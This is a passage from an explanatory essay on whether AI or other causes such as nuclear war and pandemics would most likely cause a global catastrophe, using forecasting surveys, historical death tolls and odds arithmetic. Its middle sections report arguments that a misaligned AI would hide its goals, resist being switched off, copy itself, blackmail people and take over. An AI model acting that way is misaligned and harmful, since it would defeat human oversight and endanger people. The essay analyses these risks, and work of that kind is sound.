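Deadlines after 2100 could also change the comparison between groups. In the survey about extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. The later deadline narrows the gap between the groups from a factor of six to a little over two. These forecasts don't separate AI from other causes, so they can't give AI's share of the risk, but they suggest that a 2100 deadline excludes much of the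 risk the superforecasters expect and little of the risk the AI experts expect.

### Splitting the gap between experts and superforecasters

Specialists in the XPT were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI and the long run, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. If they had been more pessimistic about everything to the same degree, AI's share would have been the same for both groups. Odds make it possible to measure how far that was from being the case. Since the odds are a/b, the ratio between two groups' odds splits into two factors:

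(odds for experts) / (odds for superforecasters) = (a for experts / a for superforecasters) × (b for superforecasters / b for experts)

The XPT's superforecasters put AI risk by 2100 at 2.13% and total risk at 9.05%, which leaves 6.92% for other causes. The experts put them at 12% and 20%, which leaves 8%. The odds that AI is the cause of a catastrophe are therefore 0.31 for the superforecasters and 1.5 for the experts, a ratio of about 4.9. AI risk contributes a factor of 5.6 to this ratio and non-AI risk a factor of 0.87. The whole difference therefore comes from the experts' higher estimate of AI risk, while their slightly higher estimate of the other risks brings the two groups' shares a little closer together.

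The result is very different for extinction. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for AI and 1% in total, which leaves 0.62% for other causes. The experts gave 3% and 6%, which leaves 3%. The experts' AI risk is about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and their non-AI risk is about five times as high. Most of this disagreement cancels when AI risk is divided by non-AI risk, so the odds that AI is the cause differ only by a factor of 1.6. AI's share of the risk is 38% for the superforecasters and 50% for the experts.

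The table shows what the superforecasters' share would be if they replaced one of their two numbers with the experts' number.

| Superforecasters' share for AI, by 2100 | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| With their own numbers | 24% | 38% |
| With the experts' AI risk | 63% | 83% |
| With the experts' non-AI risk | 21% | 11% |
| With both of the experts' numbers | 60% | 50% |

Two groups can therefore have similar shares while disagreeing widely about AI. For example, the experts and superforecasters seem fairly close if you compare only their shares for extinction.

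The Forecasting Research Institute did not report these shares, which are calculated from published medians. They are least reliable for the experts, because the experts' 20% total risk comes from a wider group than their 12% AI risk. The 8% left over for non-AI risks is too low. The 13 nuclear experts and the 45 experts from other fields both gave nuclear weapons alone an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, which leaves nothing for pathogens, climate change or anything else.

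If the AI experts' non-AI risk was really 12%, their share for AI would be 50%, and their odds would be about 3.2 times the superforecasters' instead of 4.9 times. The AI factor of 5.6 would still be much larger than the non-AI factor, which would be 0.58. For their share to fall to the superforecasters' 24%, their non-AI risk would have to be 39%. So for global catastrophes, it still seems that these two groups gave different shares because they disagreed about AI.

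The extinction split is less certain, because the medians for the separate causes account for so little of the superforecasters' 0.62%. But there is separate evidence that the groups disagreed more about other causes of extinction than about other causes of a global catastrophe. The nuclear experts' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters' (8% against 4%), while their estimate for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high (0.55% against 0.074%). The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some participants doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, while others thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause one.

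The experts were more pessimistic about some risks, but not all. Both groups put the probability of extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, as Karger told 80,000 Hours. Forecasters can start from a long geological record of asteroid impacts, but they have no such record for AI or nuclear winter.

### Why multiplying averages can mislead

The formulas so far apply to one person's beliefs, not to averages over a group. For the optimist and the pessimist built from the Metaculus quartiles in the first section, the mean share (45%) times the mean base probability (33%) is 14.85%, but their mean AI risk is 20.55%. It would be 9.15% if they swapped shares.

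The missing piece is the *covariance*, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same people. With s for a person's share and p for the same person's base probability,

mean of (s × p) = (mean of s) × (mean of p) + covariance of s and p

The covariance is the average, across people, of each person's difference from the mean share multiplied by their difference from the mean base probability. Before the swap, the pessimist is 30 points above the mean share and 19 points above the mean base probability, and the optimist is equally far below both. Each product is 0.30 × 0.19 = 0.057, so the covariance is 5.7 percentage points. After the swap it is −5.7 points. Adding the covariance to 14.85% gives the correct mean in both cases.

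The covariance is positive if people disagree about AI but agree about wars and pandemics, because a higher AI risk raises both the base probability and AI's share of it. It is negative if they disagree only about the other dangers. Ann and Bo, the invented forecasters who both had an AI risk of 4%, are an extreme case of this. Their mean base probability is 22.5% and their mean share is 45%, so multiplying the means gives an AI risk of about 10%, two and a half times what either of them believes.

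A third possibility is that people differ in how high they estimate all risks but agree on AI's share. A person who gives 2% for AI and 3% for everything else has the same AI share, 40%, as a person who gives 20% and 30%. If people differ only in this way, the covariance is zero and multiplying the means is exact. XPT participants partly fit this pattern, since those who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. But the experts and superforecasters also disagreed specifically about AI, which raises the covariance.

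Dividing the mean AI risk by the mean base probability has a related problem, because it gives an average of people's shares in which each person counts in proportion to their base probability. For the Metaculus optimist and pessimist, before they swap shares, this average is 62%, above the plain mean of 45%, because the pessimist counts almost four times as much as the optimist. Both numbers are valid, but the 62% is AI's part of all the risk that the two people see, while the 45% is the average of their shares.

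The exact rule for means has no equivalent for medians, so Metaculus's 13.2% can't be corrected. The only full solution is to collect both numbers from each person and do the arithmetic separately for each, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the rapid and slow scenarios in LEAP.

### When AI changes the other risks

AI may change the non-AI risk, although it is convenient to treat that risk as fixed. According to Hadshar's summary of the XPT's debates, some participants named nuclear weapons, bioweapons and attacks on supply chains as ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Others replied that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar division among LEAP's experts in 2026. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those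 who gave it a low share thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial even without AI.

The best numerical evidence concerns epidemics. In a separate study by the same institute, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated how progress in large language models would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the median expert thought that certain AI milestones would raise the annual risk of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%. A global catastrophe would have to kill about 8,000 times that many people, so the same fivefold increase may not apply to it.

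If it did, the effect on AI's share could be large. The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8% by 2100. Suppose this figure excludes any help from AI, and such help would multiply the risk by five, to 4%. The total risk would rise from 9.05% to 12.25%. AI's share would fall from 24% to 17% if the additional epidemics count as biological catastrophes, and rise to 44% if they count as AI catastrophes. In this example, the classification affects AI's share more than the choice of overlap formula does.

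AI could also make other catastrophes less likely, for example by speeding up vaccine development or detecting outbreaks sooner. The earlier forecaster had an AI risk of 5% and a non-AI risk of 10%. If AI halved the non-AI risk, the total would fall from 15% to 10% and AI's share would rise from 33% to 50%. Without AI, the total would also be 10%, all of it non-AI risk. Abandoning AI would therefore not reduce the total risk in this example, even though AI accounts for half of it.

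LEAP's forecasts show little sign that AI progress has a large net effect on non-AI risk. Subtracting the median AI risk from the median total risk leaves about 5% whether progress is rapid or slow. The experts may expect AI's harm and protection to cancel out, or they may have counted most AI-assisted wars and epidemics as AI catastrophes, which would include the extra danger in the AI risk.

Non-AI dangers can also increase AI risk. The encyclopedia entry *Compound existential risk* gives an example of dangers that are worse together than separately: climate change could raise international tensions and so trigger an AI race. Karger told 80,000 Hours that a war between major powers might similarly lead to a crash program to build better AI, much as the Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, and that better AI might in turn make biological attacks easier.

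How such links affect the share depends on the counting rule. A war that starts an AI race but kills far fewer than a tenth of humanity raises AI's share under any rule, because it increases the AI hazard before the first global catastrophe has happened. A war that kills a tenth of humanity is itself the first catastrophe. If it then starts an AI race or destroys chip factories, it can change the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe this century, but not the chance that AI causes the first.

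## The case that AI would be the most likely cause

People who think AI would be the most likely cause of a global catastrophe often start by comparing it with older dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and epidemics and volcanoes for as long as there have been people, yet none of them has clearly killed a tenth of humanity within five years. AI is new and its abilities are still growing. A system more capable than people could also use any of the older dangers as a weapon and get around people's efforts to stop it. On this view, the more people a catastrophe kills, the more likely it is that AI, rather than another danger, caused it.

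### What the record rules out

The older dangers have never caused a global catastrophe, but only because the definition requires the deaths to occur within five years. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the XPT, probably no event in recorded history would qualify, because even the Black Death's deaths were spread over decades.

The absence of a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons since 1945 is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If nuclear weapons had a constant 1% chance each year of causing one, the chance of getting through those 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or 44%. The same annual risk would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 slightly more likely than not. If the annual risk were only 0.1%, the chance of getting through the 81 years would be 92%. That outcome is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate,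 although the higher estimate is ten times as large.

The record is more convincing for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it provides almost no evidence about engineered pathogens, which are nearly as new as AI. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Toby Ord names nuclear weapons and climate change as the first risks that humanity created for itself, and expects engineered pandemics and unaligned AI to follow within a hundred years.

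Because AI has no historical record, history can't set an upper limit on the estimate, but that doesn't make AI dangerous. In a chapter of *The Precipice*, reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord calls the case for AI the most speculative one for any major risk in the book. He adds that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as asteroids. To rank AI as the most likely cause, a forecaster needs an argument about what AI could do and why it would do it.

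### The argument from greater intelligence

Ord's argument, which also appears in shortened form in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), begins by comparing humans with other species. Humans can choose their future, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, and Ord attributes this to human mental abilities. If researchers built an AI that surpassed people in almost every domain, people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Ord argues that without a very good plan for keeping control, people should expect to lose the power to choose their future.

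Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance around ten million years ago, and gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans do.

Ord explains why it is hard to use reinforcement learning to build AI whose goals match people's. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for some actions so that it learns to collect more reward. Either the designers specify what earns a reward or the system infers it from watching people. Ord thinks neither method can capture human values, which are too subtle to write down and differ from person to person. A highly capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it collect reward. It would also have a reason to hide this until people could no longer resist.

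Ord then describes how such a system might take control without any robots. It copies itself onto thousands of computers, takes over millions more, steals money through them, and pays, blackmails or persuades people to work for it. Human criminals have already done all of these things. The system would then have about as much power as a large criminal organization. Ord admits the next step is more speculative. The system might improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons, manipulate the leaders of major powers or get its human followers to use weapons of mass destruction.

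On Ord's account, nuclear weapons and pathogens are also tools that an AI could use. Unlike a virus, a capable AI could study people's efforts to stop it and change its plan when they changed theirs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more confident version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes their argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that its makers can't control what it ends up wanting. They point out that evolution favored people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream. They expect a fight between humanity and a superintelligent AI to go like one between cavalry from 1825 and a modern army.

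The comparison with other species has weaknesses. Gorillas didn't design humans, test them or decide whether to release them. Kraus makes a similar point about evolution, which had no engineers who could pause the process, try clever test cases and change the result. The comparison is also a better argument for loss of control than for mass death, because gorillas lost control of their future and still exist.

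Ord wrote in 2020 that even the people who urged caution expected human-level AI to take decades. In the 2016 survey he used, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. More recent forecasts give earlier dates for AI of roughly this kind. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite 2047 from a later survey of researchers and 2032 from the median forecast on Metaculus. If such AI arrives earlier, it has more years before 2100 in which to cause a catastrophe, and people have less time to make it safe.

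### Ability and inclination

An AI that could use every weapon might never use one, just as governments have been able to start a nuclear war for decades and haven't. The argument that AI would be the most likely cause needs several things to be true together. Astral Codex Ten breaks extinction by AI into three conditions, which are that human-level AI arrives by 2100, that an AI wants to kill everyone, and that it succeeds.

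The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated probabilities for a chain of this kind, with a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI capable of strategic planning. Each later number assumes that the earlier claims are true: 80% that there will be strong incentives to build it, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than ones that seek power, and 65% that some deployed systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. Although each number is at least 40%, their product is only about 14%, and that is the probability of a trillion dollars of damage, which is far less severe than 800 million deaths.

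AI's share of the total risk can depend heavily on one estimate. A forecaster might think that advanced AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, that some powerful system then has a 20% chance of pursuing goals that conflict badly with human survival, and that such a system has a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. Multiplying these gives an AI risk of 9%. If the non-AI risk is 8%, AI's share is 53%. A second forecaster who lowers the 20% to 5% but agrees with everything else gets an AI risk of 2.25% and a share of 22%. The two disagree about whether AI is a greater risk than all other causes combined because they disagree about how hard it is to give AI the right goals.

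Kraus thinks this is an open question, and so is whether a misaligned AI would win. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could stop Sable at each obstacle in the story. AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI systems could read everything that a more capable one writes. There might also be billions of other AI agents by then, and some might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal.

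Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied with two colleagues whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things it would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
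- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI without all four would fail, but thought it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity probably requires less, because the AI wouldn't need to outlast human society or have the goal of killing everyone.

Catastrophes from other causes also require several steps, so counting steps only for AI can make it look unlikely by comparison. A nuclear catastrophe, for example, needs a crisis, a decision to launch, escalation to large numbers of warheads, and then enough deaths from blast and famine. AI could also cause a catastrophe without a misaligned AI taking over. Growiec and Prettner note that their analysis leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk from AI should therefore be higher than the risk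 from takeover.

### Takeover without mass death

An AI system may not need to kill anyone to take control. Ord says that a takeover needn't involve extinction. A takeover that left people alive but permanently without control would count toward p(doom) but not as a global catastrophe.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people alive will die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. People could die during the takeover, because killing them might make it more likely to succeed, or afterwards, as a side effect of rapid industrial growth that boils the oceans or uses up the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks it less likely that an AI would actively want people dead.

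These numbers don't directly give the chance that a takeover kills more than 10% of people, but they do limit it. Call that chance *q*. Takeovers above the threshold kill at most 100% of people, and the others kill at most 10%. For the average to be 50%,

q × 100% + (1 − q) × 10% ≥ 50%

so *q* is at least 44%. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's average and sees a 10% chance of a takeover should therefore see between a 4.4% and a 10% chance of one that kills over a tenth of humanity. The range for a global catastrophe starts lower, since the deaths would also have to fall within five years. Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for extinction, and counts some forced changes to people's minds as deaths.

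Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one.

Greenblatt's estimate depends on whether the AI would care about people even slightly. Keeping everyone alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a very weak preference might be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%. A commenter on the post put it no higher than 10–15%, which would mean that most takeovers end in extinction. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that an AI would most likely use up the Earth for its own purposes and wipe out humanity in the process.

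A takeover could also be slow and peaceful. Growiec and Prettner describe how companies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. The AI would not need to be hostile or conscious. Growiec and Prettner expect the result to be irreversible, and extinction could follow at once or much later. If extinction came after 2100, the Metaculus question about a global catastrophe could still resolve as No, even if a forecaster was right about the takeover.

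### Why AI's share may grow with the death toll

Most disasters become less dangerous to people who survive the initial harm. Nuclear explosions end, and epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect. Vermeer calculates that even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI with the goal of human extinction could then look for the survivors.

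Vermeer's work on climate gives another example of how a deliberate agent might add to the danger. Vermeer's team didn't think that faster warming from carbon dioxide could cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Nobody would release that much by accident, but an AI that controlled chemical plants might do it on purpose.

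A superintelligent AI may not need to hunt down survivors to kill them. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* compares such an AI to a technological civilization. Unlike a bomb or a disease, such a civilization isn't limited by a blast radius or stopped by antibodies. The AI's factories and waste heat could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even for people it had never tried to find. This argument assumes that someone builds such a system, that it takes control and that it doesn't care about people at all.

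Vermeer's team considered an AI that uses nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This seems to contradict AISafety.info, but AISafety.info considers an AI that has already taken over and is rebuilding the planet.

On Metaculus, the median forecast of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people has fallen by more than half since late 2024.

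| Date | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 65% | – |
| October 2024 | 68% | 226 |
| December 2024 | 57% | 230 |
| February 2025 | 50% | – |
| September to November 2025 | 30% | 309 |

In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 57%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 24% to 88%. The median later fell to 30% while the number of forecasters rose by 79, or about a third. The newcomers may have been less pessimistic. Forecasters may also have come to expect smaller AI disasters, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, rather than a takeover.

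Even 30% is high compared with the other causes. In autumn 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of reaching 95% at 8% for a biological catastrophe and 5% for a nuclear one. In January 2025, they put it at 24% for "other risks", based on only 30 forecasters.

These numbers show how AI's share changes with severity. Among catastrophes that kill at least 95% of people,

odds that AI is the cause = (odds for all global catastrophes) × (AI's chance of reaching 95% / other causes' chance of reaching 95%)

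In October 2024, AI's share of all global catastrophes on Metaculus was 37%, or odds of 0.59. The chance that a catastrophe would become a near-extinction was 68% if AI caused it. If that chance was 8% for all other causes together, the odds that AI would be the cause of a near-extinction were 0.59 × 68/8 = 5.0, a share of 83%. With the most recent readings, which are 25% for AI's share of all catastrophes and 30% for the chance that an AI catastrophe becomes a near-extinction, the odds are 1/3 × 30/8 = 1.25, a share of 56%. AI is therefore still slightly more likely than all other causes combined to cause a near-extinction, but not if the figure for the other causes is much above 8%. If it were 24%, AI's share would be 29%.

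The older Metaculus table, from September 2023, shows the same pattern more strongly. AI made up about half of the catastrophe risk when the separate causes were added together, but 93% of the near-extinction risk (with no figure for natural pandemics).

Growiec and Prettner write that experts broadly agree that advanced AI is the main contributor to the risk of human extinction this century. That describes most of these forecasts reasonably well, but AI could be the main extinction risk without being the most likely cause of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

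### What concerned researchers said in 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This comes close to a claim about AI's share of catastrophic risk, since Coxon ranks AI above nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but he doesn't compare it with natural dangers.

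Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and personally estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and isn't clearly on track to get one. The estimate is about future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low.

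Hubinger's 10% is the risk from AI, not AI's share of the total risk. The XPT superforecasters put the non-AI risk at around 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade, which would make AI's share 10/11, or 91%. The latest Metaculus medians imply about 4% a decade for other causes, which would make the share 71%. AI's share would fall below half only if other causes had more than a 10% chance of producing a global catastrophe in the same ten years, well above both estimates. By contrast, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing even a tenth of humanity by 2050.

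Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried. One reason to take insiders seriously is that they see models before the public does. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that favor them. Coxon had just quit one of those companies, so a financial motive explains Coxon's warning less well.

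Christiano had long expected gradual progress and a good chance of making AI safe, but now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). On joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that most people could die. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was not unreasonable. A month earlier, Hinton had put the risk at 10–20% and said that anyone who gives a number is making a wild guess.

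Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, also thinks any number is a wild guess. But Axios reports that he considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If the two disasters are of similar size, that puts AI's share of the risk below one half, however likely either disaster is.

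## The case that another cause would be more likely

A person can share LeCun's view that nuclear war is the greater danger without knowing what AI will be able to do. War and disease killed on an enormous scale long before modern technology, and the means to do worse exist today. Russia and the United States could start a nuclear war at any time. An AI catastrophe would require developments that haven't happened yet, starting with a system capable enough to cause one. Even that system would need a way to kill more than 800 million people, and the ways people usually suggest are nuclear weapons and pathogens. On this view, people can already cause such disasters without AI, and AI is a less direct way to cause them.

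Some people who hold this view think one other cause, usually nuclear war, is more likely than AI. Others think only that all the other causes combined are more likely than AI.

### The worst events on record

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He later published the analysis on LessWrong as *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. The last column below spreads each event's deaths evenly over its calendar years. The influenza lasted only three years, so its whole toll counts.

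| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of world population | Share per five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 million | 27.2% | 17% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Mongol conquests | 1206–1405 | 41 million | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| An Lushan Rebellion (China) | 755–763 | 13 million | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% | 2.2% |
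| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% | 2.2% |

On these figures, the Black Death would meet the 10% threshold, and it is the only event that clearly does. The timing of the deaths within the eight years doesn't matter, because either the first four years or the last four must contain at least half of them, which is 13.6% of humanity. Astral Codex Ten doubts that any recorded event qualifies, but it assumes the plague killed about 20% of people over a few decades, so it differs from these figures more on how long the plague lasted than on how many people died. Steinhardt warns that many of the old death tolls are guesswork, but if the deaths were spread evenly over the eight years, this toll would have to be about 70% too high for the plague to miss the threshold.

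The Plague of Justinian qualifies only if two thirds of its deaths fell within five years. The Mongol conquests killed almost a tenth of humanity, but over two centuries. Notes at the end of Steinhardt's draft include a guess of 1.5–2% for their worst five years. The Second World War and the 1918 influenza would reach only about half of the threshold if they had happened together. (An older version of Steinhardt's list gives the war 91 million deaths, or 4%, which is still far too few.)

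Steinhardt turns this record into a yearly rate. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade, which is about one every 50 years. Across the whole list, an event's frequency seems to be roughly inversely proportional to its severity, so events that kill 10% should be ten times rarer than events that kill 1%. That gives a risk of 0.2% a year. Over the 74 years from now to the end of 2100, the chance of at least one is

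1 − e^(−0.002 × 74) = 14%

This is probably too high. With 11 events above 1%, the rule predicts five or six above 2% and one above 10%, but only the Second World War and the 1918 influenza exceeded 2%, and nothing since 1500 has come near 10%. Counting the largest events directly gives lower numbers. The two plagues are the only events in about 2,000 years that killed more than 10% of humanity in under a decade, which implies a chance of 0.1% a year, or 7% by 2100. If only the Black Death meets the five-year rule, the chance by 2100 is 3.6%.

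History therefore supports a non-AI risk of between 4% and 14% by 2100. The estimates from the XPT's superforecasters, about 7%, and LEAP's experts, about 5%, are both within this range. Metaculus users recently left about 26% for causes other than AI, which is well above the range and would imply a catastrophe of this size roughly every 250 years. Combining 7% from history with LEAP's 5% for AI gives AI a 5/12 share of the risk, or 42%.

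These rates hold only if the future resembles the past, and there are reasons to adjust them in both directions. Large famines have nearly disappeared. Steinhardt counts nine that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century, and one in the second half. Major wars fell from five to one between the same periods, a decline Steinhardt attributes to American dominance and fears may not last.

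A more basic objection is that history contains no technology comparable to AI. Steinhardt agrees that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, and counts that as a reason to lower the estimate for AI. But apart from large natural events, the causes on his list are either organisms that copy themselves and meet victims with no defenses, such as plague bacteria, or groups of people who coordinate to take land and power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers could train them to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Steinhardt, who assembled the list, doesn't think it favors the older causes. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to a historical risk of 5% over 25 years, which makes AI's share of the total 67%.

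*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks for a precedent outside human history by estimating what share of species die out when a more capable species appears. The estimates run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted mean of 6.69%. This range is too wide to help either side much, since a forecaster can get very different answers by choosing which species to compare with humanity.

The historical case for other causes mainly concerns disasters that most people survive, and it is much weaker for extinction. An analysis of data since 1816 put the yearly probability of extinction through war at "astronomically low" levels, and *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* later fitted statistical distributions to the deaths in wars between 1400 and 2000. Past wars can't settle how likely war is to cause extinction, because none of them involved thousands of nuclear weapons.

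### Nuclear war

In the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (October 2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median specialist gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Answers varied widely within both groups, with the middle half of specialists ranging from 1% to 18.5% and the middle half of superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. In a separate sample of the American public, the median was 10%.

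None of the main ways a nuclear war could start depends on a new technology. The median specialist gave a 25% chance that China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. The specialists thought fighting between Russia and the United States that kills at least 500 people would roughly triple the risk, but they put the chance of such fighting at only 5%. Participants with low estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and argued that most leaders are rational enough for the prospect of retaliation to deter them.

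Ten million deaths is only about 0.12% of humanity, so these answers are for a much smaller disaster than a global catastrophe. There is no reliable way to convert them to the 10% threshold. In Steinhardt's data, fast events that kill 0.1% of people occur at 40 times the estimated rate for events that kill 10%. Applying that ratio would reduce the specialists' 5% to about 0.13%. But if every nuclear war that kills 10 million people escalates until it has killed a tenth of humanity, the probability remains 5%. The survey does provide an upper limit of 5%, since a war that kills 800 million people has also killed 10 million.

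The XPT used the 10% threshold, and its nuclear specialists' answers imply a probability of about 2.7% by 2045. Compared with the 5% estimate from 2024, this suggests that a little over half of the wars that kill 10 million people would become global catastrophes. However, the two estimates come from different groups, and the XPT had only 13 nuclear specialists.

The same comparison fails for superforecasters. Their XPT answers from 2022 work out to about a 1.4% chance by 2045 of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, but the superforecasters of 2024 gave only a 1% chance of one that kills 10 million people. The larger disaster can't be more likely than the smaller one, so either superforecasters became less worried between the two surveys, or the difference comes from who answered and how carefully.

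Superforecasters are the main group in these studies that ranks nuclear war above AI. Their more recent estimate gives a 1% chance by 2045 of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, which becomes about 3.7% by 2100 at a constant yearly rate. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, so the newer estimate supports their ranking only if more than about 58% of those wars would go on to kill a tenth of humanity.

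XPT participants had trouble choosing a historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to start from, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Most teams put the rate at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice can change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

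Some participants instead listed near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. Ten near misses with a 2% chance each come to 0.2 expected wars in 77 years, or 0.26% a year. At 0.5% each, the rate is 0.065% a year. The historical record can't show which estimate is right, so forecasts of nuclear war still rest largely on judgment, even though nuclear war has a longer history than AI.

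### Famine after a nuclear war

Whether a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity depends mostly on what it would do to food supplies. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the ground. Xia, Robock and colleagues point out in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* that soot at that height spreads around the world, so harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

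Xia and colleagues simulated how six nuclear wars, each producing between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, would affect major crops and wild-caught fish. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They expect adaptations such as wasting less food to make little difference.

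CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people* reports that the largest modeled war, which lasts a week and involves 4,400 weapons, would directly kill 360 million people, or about 4.5% of humanity. This is less than half of the threshold. In the smallest war, hunger would kill 255 million people, or about 3%. The model estimates the food supply two years after the war, so most of the deaths should occur well within five years.

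On these estimates, even an all-out war between the United States and Russia wouldn't be a global catastrophe without the famine, while a regional war between India and Pakistan could be one if famine followed. A forecaster who doubts the famine should therefore assign a very low probability to nuclear war causing a catastrophe at the 10% threshold, even if they think a nuclear war is quite likely.

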